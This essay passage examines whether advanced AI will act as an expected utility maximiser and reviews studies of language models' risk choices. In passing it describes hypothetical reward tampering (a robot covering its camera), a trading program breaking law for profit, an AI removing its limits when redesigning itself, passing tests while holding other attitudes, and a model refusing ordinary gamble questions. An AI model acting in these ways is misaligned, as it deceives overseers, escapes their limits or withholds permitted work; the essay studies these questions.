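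Planning ahead can also protect an agent that violates independence. Yudkowsky's money pump for Allais's preferences, like Nora's, works only if the agent would choose differently once a random event has gone one way. An "updateless" agent would avoid the loss by resolute choice, settling on a whole plan beforehand and keeping to it, still giving weight to possibilities that it later learned had not come about. Bales notes that Scott Garrabrant suggested in 2022 that the argument for expected utility fails under a rival decision theory. People may find it hard to stick to a plan they no longer like, but a programmer could build an AI that does so every time.

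### Whether capable AI would avoid exploitation

Engineers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and companies will drop the systems that perform badly. This should make the surviving systems less exploitable, but Bales doubts that it will make them immune to exploitation. He points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If companies can prosper with such boards, the cycles must do them little harm, or voting must have benefits that outweigh the harm.

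The likely explanation is that hardly anyone can exploit a board's cyclic preferences. A cheat would have to know the preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control all three plans. The same may be true of an AI with cyclic preferences. A cheat could also use lies, threats or better information, which work even on perfect expected utility maximisers.

Consistency also has disadvantages. Engineers who work on removing inconsistencies have less time to improve other things, such as the system's understanding of finance. Full consistency may also require more computation than any machine can do. Bales adds a stranger disadvantage for an AI that designs its own successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers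 paying for something worse.

Bales concludes that competitive pressure will probably push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face or where someone might really exploit them. Yudkowsky's conclusion is not much stronger. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, and predicts only that a very advanced AI would look approximately consistent to us, because we wouldn't be clever enough to spot its remaining errors. This is plausible, but it leaves open how good the approximation would be.

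### States of the world and whole histories

In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that even if every advanced AI acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, this implies nothing about its behaviour. If utility can depend on whole histories, any behaviour fits some utility function, even that of a robot that only twitches. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had suggested.

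AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* by comparing the twitching robot to someone who flies abroad and then comes home. This person has paid an airline to end up where they started, but they wanted the trip, so they haven't lost anything. If they had wanted only to be in the best city, and had gone in a circle by mistake, they would have had a reason to change. AI Impacts concludes that an agent's consistency depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it. If a system becomes more consistent by its own standards, its behaviour will often change visibly.

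This reply works only if an AI has real preferences that explain what it does, which the as-if reading doesn't assume. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that some systems may have no such preferences, and that consistency doesn't logically require an AI to pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise calls Shah's argument technically sound, but holds that satisfying the axioms is still connected to pursuing goals in an important way.

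Many people who worry about advanced AI are thinking of a narrower class of agents, whose utility depends only on the state of the world and not on how it came about. The agents in Yudkowsky's examples care about how many lives they save or how much fruit they end up with, so using up resources only to return to where they started is always a loss. For such agents, the theory rules out a good deal of behaviour. But the restriction to states of the world is an extra assumption that the axioms don't imply.

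Two trading programs can both maximise expected utility and still act differently because their utility functions differ. The first program's utility equals the day's profit. The second copies the first program's trade if it is legal and otherwise makes no trade, and its utility is 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it. Suppose the best legal trade would earn $10,000 and an illegal one would earn $50,000. The first program makes the illegal trade, and the second makes no trade. On any day when the most profitable trade is legal, they earn the same amount.

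An agent's concerns can also be narrow. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat every human player without trying to hack its opponent's computer. Its skill at chess does not imply that it has any goals outside the game.

### Whether the theory makes predictions in advance

In a 2021 written conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions that people had made using expected utility theory. Yudkowsky said there were few striking ones, because people had usually reached the same predictions earlier by simpler reasoning. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this with evolutionary theory's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. He said that if evolutionary theory were false, organisms could have evolved to enjoy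 rolling down hills instead.

Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are the best protection against this. He accepted that expected utility is well defined in limited artificial settings, but feared that outside them it might be only a suggestive metaphor, like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows".

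Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to find Neptune, but nobody expects to find a planet using arithmetic or probability theory. He thought we should ask instead how we know that a particular thing in the world resembles the mathematical idea. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but it doesn't resolve Ngo's doubt about AI, because we still need evidence that future AI systems will resemble expected utility maximisers. Yudkowsky said that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. Humans fit the theory only roughly, as people's choices in Allais's problem show.

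A commenter on the conversation made a prediction that biologists could test. Bacteria need several resources, such as energy and amino acids, and can often convert one into another. If a cell uses its resources efficiently, we should be able to assign each resource a value so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. Suppose a cell can turn two units of A into one of B, and one unit of B back into one of A. The first reaction is worthwhile only if B is worth at least twice as much as A, and the second only if A is worth at least as much as B. They can't both be true, so the cell should run at most one of these reactions at a time.

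The commenter expected some exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to respond quickly to changes. But if a cell wasted resources and biologists could find no hidden benefit, the commenter would count that heavily against the theory. Ngo called this a very useful example of an advance prediction, and thought collecting more of them was one of the most promising ways to bring other people's understanding of the subject closer to Yudkowsky's. The bacteria example works as a prediction because the modeller decides beforehand that the outcomes are amounts of particular chemicals. A similar prediction about an AI would require knowing what the AI cares about.

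### Maximising a quantity and training on reward

Some systems are programmed with an explicit objective. A route planner, for example, estimates the expected travel time of each route and picks the fastest. If an engineer replaces expected travel time with expected fuel use in the code, the planner will choose routes that save fuel.

Reinforcement learning works differently. An engineer specifies a reward, which is a score for the system's actions, and a training program adjusts the system so that actions with high scores become more likely. Consider a very simple system that presses either a red or a blue button. A single adjustable number, θ, determines its probability of pressing red:

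*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Suppose only red earns a reward *r*. After each red press, the training program adds *r* × (1 − *p*) to θ. If θ starts at 0 and *r* is 1, the probability of pressing red is 50% at first, 62% after one red press and 71% after two. Eventually the system presses red almost every time.

The reward appears in the formula that changes θ, but the system doesn't use it when choosing a button. If the engineer stops training and then offers a reward for blue, the system will keep pressing red. It has acquired a tendency to press red, and nothing in it corresponds to wanting a reward.

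More capable systems may well develop goals, but the reward alone doesn't determine which ones. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor, which during training happens only when the floor is clean. A robot that wants clean floors, a robot that wants its camera to show clean floors and a robot that wants the reward itself will then behave alike and earn the same reward. They will behave differently only once they can cover the lens with a picture of a clean floor, which the last two have a reason to do and the first doesn't.

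Training a system with reward may lead it to value reward for its own sake, but this is only one possible result. Even if training found the behaviour with the highest expected reward in every training situation, engineers would not know what the system would do in a new one. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving children, yet many of their descendants use contraception.

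### Which preferences training might produce

Both trading programs satisfy the axioms, so we can't use decision theory to predict which one a company will end up with. Critics of the argument from exploitation have recently urged people to drop it and debate the practical questions directly: which kind of agent is easier to train, which kind people will want to use, and which kind will keep its preferences as it grows more capable.

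Agents that pursue only results are often easier to train. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of each day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The firm could train one system for profit, then train a second to imitate the first except where the first would break a rule. This might roughly double the cost of training, which would be expensive but not prohibitive. It would also be dangerous if the first system were already capable of serious harm.

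Another approach, called MONA, changes the reward. Engineers usually train a system to maximise its expected total reward over time. Under MONA, they reward each action according to its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of it. The system then has less to gain from taking several steps to tamper with its future rewards.

Companies have a reason to prefer agents that respect limits, because customers are wary of systems that will do anything for a result and can cause expensive trouble. Some people expect agents without limits to win anyway, because they think limits make a system less competitive and a race between companies could outweigh customers' caution. They also fear that a very capable AI would find loopholes in its limits, or remove them when it redesigned itself because it didn't regard them as part of its real goals. People see some of their own rules this way but not others.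 An employee may resent having to ask for permission and drop the habit as soon as possible, but few people who are kind to their partners would want to get rid of their kindness. Researchers can't yet reliably tell which attitude a much more advanced AI would take to its training, because a system with either attitude could behave well during testing.

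## What language models do when they choose under risk

Nobody can yet observe how a much more advanced AI would choose, but researchers can offer gambles to existing language models and record which ones the models choose. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues did this for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), using methods that economists developed to study people.

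### A gamble for twenty tokens

In their basic test, the researchers tell a model that it is playing a choice game. It can choose either a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and otherwise nothing, or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. (The tokens are imaginary points, not the fragments of text that language models process.) They ask about each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and fit a smooth curve to how often the model takes the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that took the sure amount 20% of the time at 7 tokens and 80% of the time at 8 would have a certainty equivalent of about 7.5.

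The gamble has an expected value of 10, but a risk-neutral model can score slightly less because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens. A model that always gambles when offered a sure 9 and always takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5. It loses no expected value by taking the sure 10, which equals the expected value of the gamble. This is presumably why Mikaelson and colleagues count a score of 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral.

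The test covered fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-sized models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less regularly. The smallest size started at 8.97 and had dropped to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, while the middle size rose from 7.23 to 10.02 in a single generation. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

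The newer models also gave steadier answers. A real preference about the gamble shouldn't depend on which option comes first on the page, so Mikaelson and colleagues varied the order, the answer format, and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together. For four recent models, they also tried 37 wordings of the question and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. The table shows how far each change moved the certainty equivalent, in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation when the question stayed the same, and the others are the largest differences between versions. (The rows for wordings and extra sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions.)

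| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Extra sentence | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Amounts shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A larger number means a less stable model, so Anthropic's Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper describes it in one sentence as the most stable.

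### Why newer models are steadier

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate the expected value and choose by it, rather than making a judgement that may change with the wording of the question. In support, they found that early models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the amounts together or could write out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

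The older models seem to have been able to calculate expected value even when they chose against it. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on a wider set of gambles, many of them embedded in realistic stories. Two other AI models then classified the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most of the models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. The older models had often worked out the answer and then chosen differently because of the story. Even when the models did choose by expected value, GPT-4o ignored the story in 35% of its replies and GPT-5.6 in 93%.

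So the change appears to be in how the models use the sum. This conclusion assumes that their written reasoning shows how they reached their answers, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such reasoning often does not.

Steadiness under rewording is also limited evidence that a model maximises expected value, because a model will be steady if it applies any single rule every time, including "never risk the bridge". In some of the stories, a bad result had a stated and irreversible consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models avoided the risk in these stories even when taking it had the higher expected value, and rewording moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 for the gamble's worse outcome to 1 for its better one. In stories where a bad result just meant less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved the certainty equivalents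 of cautious models by 0.15 to 0.24.

### Larger stakes and other people's tokens

With 20 tokens at stake, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral and consistent, but in another experiment it became risk-averse as the stakes grew. Models chose between a sure sum and a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from 10 dollars to 10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at 10 dollars, but at 10 million it gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk. Over the same range, the figure rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two older and smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout.

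The question stated the gamble's expected value, so arithmetic errors can't explain the growing caution. Mikaelson and colleagues think the models may be imitating people, who also become more cautious as stakes rise, or safety training may have made them careful about large consequences. They conclude that the token results are not enough to show that any model maximises expected value as a general policy.

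Expected utility theory can accommodate some of this. An agent that owned 6 million dollars, and whose utility was the logarithm of its wealth, would be almost risk-neutral for the 10-dollar gamble and would find the largest one as good as a sure 9.2 million. This matches GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at the two ends of the range, though there is no reason to think that the model's choices are based on such a fortune. Opus 5's choices are harder to fit. If it gives up 5% of the expected value at the lowest stakes, it prefers a sure $9.60 to an even chance of $5 or $15, which is equivalent to refusing an even chance of losing $4.60 or gaining $5.40. If an agent refused this bet at every level of wealth, expected utility theory would make the absurd predictions about large bets that Rabin described.

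The models also differ in how they choose for others. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to play the token gamble for themselves, for a person and for another AI, estimating what the other would prefer. Five of these models show the range of results:

| Certainty equivalent in tokens | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
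| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Most people are somewhat averse to risk, so a model trying to predict a person's choice has reason to be more cautious for the person than for itself. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, did not adjust in this way. When the researchers added that the tokens would determine something else, such as money for the person or computing power for the AI, eight of the nine models changed their choices, nearly always becoming more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol again made no adjustment.

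Anthropic's next model, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. It always refused when the tokens were its own, and 69% of the time when they belonged to a person. In a story about how much independence to give an AI, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Since the order of two options is no reason to object to a choice, the refusals are probably weak evidence of the model's attitude to risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their comparisons.

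### Treating amounts as utilities

Choosing the option with the highest expected number of tokens maximises expected utility only if each extra token is worth as much as the last. There is no reason to doubt that assumption in the token game, because the tokens can't buy anything, but it matters a great deal in other cases.

In the story about independence, a model chooses between two sets of rules for itself. One lets it make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. The other gives it an even chance of making 80 or 10 without review. In one trial the fixed number was 34. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both worked out that the gamble offered 45 on average and chose it because 45 is more than 34. The average is correct, but it justifies the choice only if the value of independence increases in proportion to the amount, and neither model gave a reason to think it does.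 In a trial where the fixed number was 14, Opus 5 also worked out the average of 45 but took the 14, writing that "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake".

Opus 5 reasoned similarly about a pension fund for teachers, which could earn a certain 6% a year for ten years or take an even chance of earning either 12% or 2% a year for the whole period. It calculated that the risky option would multiply the money by 2.16 on average and the safe one by 1.79. It still chose the safe option, mainly because a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them.

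Choosing the safe option can also maximise expected utility. Suppose the fund can pay its pensions only if its money grows by a factor of at least 1.7, and that nothing else matters. The safe option is certain to achieve this, while the risky one multiplies the money by 3.11 or 1.22 with equal probability, so it succeeds half the time. If paying the pensions has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0, the safe option has twice the expected utility. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious in this story, so they don't always treat an amount of money as equal to its utility.

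A model that does so makes an error that checking its arithmetic will not reveal. It multiplies the right probabilities by the right numbers without checking whether those numbers measure what the user wants, which is a failure of application. A benchmark that counted every departure from expected value as irrational would rank the model that considered the pensions below one that ignored them.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values additional amounts of something. All their gambles also had even odds, so a model that weighted a 50% chance correctly but treated a 1% chance as 4% would look risk-neutral in every test and could still make Allais's choices.

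### Good decisions from bad estimates

The probabilities in these gambles are given, but an agent at work usually has to estimate its own chances. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each contract paid 1 dollar for correct code and cost 1 dollar for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success before deciding whether to accept each one. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

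Every model was overconfident and remained so after several failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gradually accepted fewer contracts, eventually about half, and its profits rose, although it did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve.

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. For each level of profit so far, *w*, they found the threshold *p* that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally good, so

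*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Suppose a model has made no profit so far and is offered contracts that gain $1 on success and lose $1 on failure. It accepts only when it thinks its chance of success is above 75%. If *u*(0) is 0 and *u*(1) is 1, then *u*(−1) is −3, so losing a dollar matters three times as much to this model as gaining one. Repeating this calculation at other levels of profit gives the whole utility function.

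Barkan and colleagues report that nearly all the decisions were consistent with such thresholds, and that every fitted utility function rose with money and showed risk aversion. They conclude that the models chose roughly rationally and did badly because their estimates were too high, which would be a failure of application.

However, the fitted functions had to rise with money, because the equation makes the next dollar worth (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as the last one, and this ratio is positive for any threshold *p* between 0 and 100%. The fit therefore tests only whether the decisions follow a threshold, and a model that accepts nearly every contract will pass easily because a very low threshold fits its decisions.

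The risk aversion has other possible explanations. The instructions told the models to maximise profit but to decline any contract they weren't confident about. A model that estimates a 60% chance of success would gain 20 cents on average by accepting, yet it might decline because it doesn't count 60% as confident. A model that had already failed several times might also have good reason to discount its own estimate. If it reports 80% but acts as though its chance were 50%, it will look risk-averse even if it aims only to maximise expected profit.

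### Tests of the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms. To test completeness, they asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or couldn't decide. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between a sure 20 dollars and a gamble that paid either 30 or 10, raised the chance of 30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they mixed two options with the same third one and checked whether the preference reversed.

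Models that reasoned at length before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues consider the models that answered immediately too inconsistent for economic experiments to reveal much about their preferences.

The tests of continuity and independence reveal less about what the models prefer, because the models were instructed to maximise their monetary gain. One sample question for independence offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who likes money should take the first option, whether or not they accept independence. A wrong answer therefore shows confusion, and someone who makes Allais's choices on principle would pass the test.

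Tak and colleagues then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, without telling it what to maximise. It switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became larger. Its fitted utility function was almost a straight line, its probability weights were close to the stated probabilities, and it showed little loss aversion. So a model much smaller than GPT-5.6 can also come close to maximising expected value in simple gambles.

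The model's other choices were less orderly. It stated lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of the usual human pattern, and it required less compensation for longer waits for money. It also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance to one with an unknown chance. By itself, this preference doesn't violate expected utility theory, because an agent that assigned the unknown gamble a 50% chance would be indifferent and could choose either. Ellsberg's argument requires a second choice that conflicts with the first.

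The fitted utility function also depended on the prompt. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to pretend to be afraid, and it sometimes gambled at a loss when told to pretend to be angry. Adding a pattern for fear directly to its internal activity had a milder effect, making it more cautious but still responsive to the odds. Anyone who describes this model with one utility function therefore has to specify the prompt and any changes made to its internal activity.

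The answers may not express the model's preferences. Asked whether it preferred 20 dollars or 30, the slightly larger Qwen3-8B reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the 30 dollars. This is a normal preference for more money on the as-if reading, but on the mental-state reading it is hard to say what the model preferred, if anything.

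### Whether a wrong answer is irrational

Qian and He (2026) argue in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* that a model trained to pursue the right values may still fail to produce the answers that best serve those values. They measure this failure as the gap between the highest achievable expected utility and the expected utility the model achieves. On difficult mathematics competition problems, the gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.5, 0.51 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for the older Qwen2.5-72B.

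For mathematics and programming, they give a correct answer a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and assume that a perfectly rational reasoner would always be correct. The gap between a model and this reasoner is then the share of answers the model gets wrong, which was 43% for GPT-5.5. It seems odd to call this irrationality. A student who fails to solve an olympiad problem may be reasoning as well as anyone with her knowledge and time could, and a program falls short of Russell and Subramanian's standard only if another program on the same machine would do better.

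One experiment found an avoidable loss. Models answered the same question several times and then took the most common answer. On a set of school competition problems, this reduced the gap for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.45 with two attempts to 0.21 with 32. The model's knowledge had not changed, so many of its single answers were worse than it could have managed, although 32 attempts take 16 times as much computation as two. But the gap hardly narrowed on the hardest problems, which suggests that most of those errors came from a lack of ability.

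### Stated preferences and actions

Researchers have also fitted utilities to outcomes other than money. They ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, give each outcome a number that fits those choices, and test whether the numbers predict choices left out of the fitting. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and reported that larger models had more coherent preferences.

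Later work supports the finding that such preferences are orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies). The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain. Models answering each question at random couldn't produce this result. Expected utility theory also requires a model to weigh outcomes by their probabilities in a gamble, which a consistent ranking doesn't show. Nor does the ranking show that the model would do anything to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. The paper is about this gap between the utilities and what models do.

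Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that research on language models supports a single stable utility function that holds across tasks, so they didn't fit one to their own data. Their doubt is compatible with the 94.4%, because a model can answer one kind of question very consistently and another kind by a different rule. Opus 5, for example, was fairly close to risk-neutral about its own tokens but strongly cautious about its own independence.

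Gu, Wang and Han, in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), proposed a way to measure how far the principle a model claims to follow differs from the one that best explains its choices in specific situations. They could not apply it to Claude because it gave neutral answers when asked for its principles. Mikaelson and colleagues cite this work, along with a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with what they do as agents. They warn that their own lotteries may also fail to predict whether a model would break safety rules for a large enough gain.

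*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in tasks designed to reveal preferences with their choices in three social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain at the expense of the group. When the researchers assigned the models no persona, the answers in the preference tasks suggested more concern for other people and the environment than the models showed in the games, where they favoured their own payoffs. A utility function fitted to those answers would have predicted less selfish choices in the games than the models made.

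The modeller could treat a payoff in a game and the same payoff in a questionnaire as different outcomes, but would need an independent reason to do so, as with Ana's fruit. The paper estimates both a language model's preferences and how reliably it acts on them. Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in another, even without the instructions that had given the model its character.
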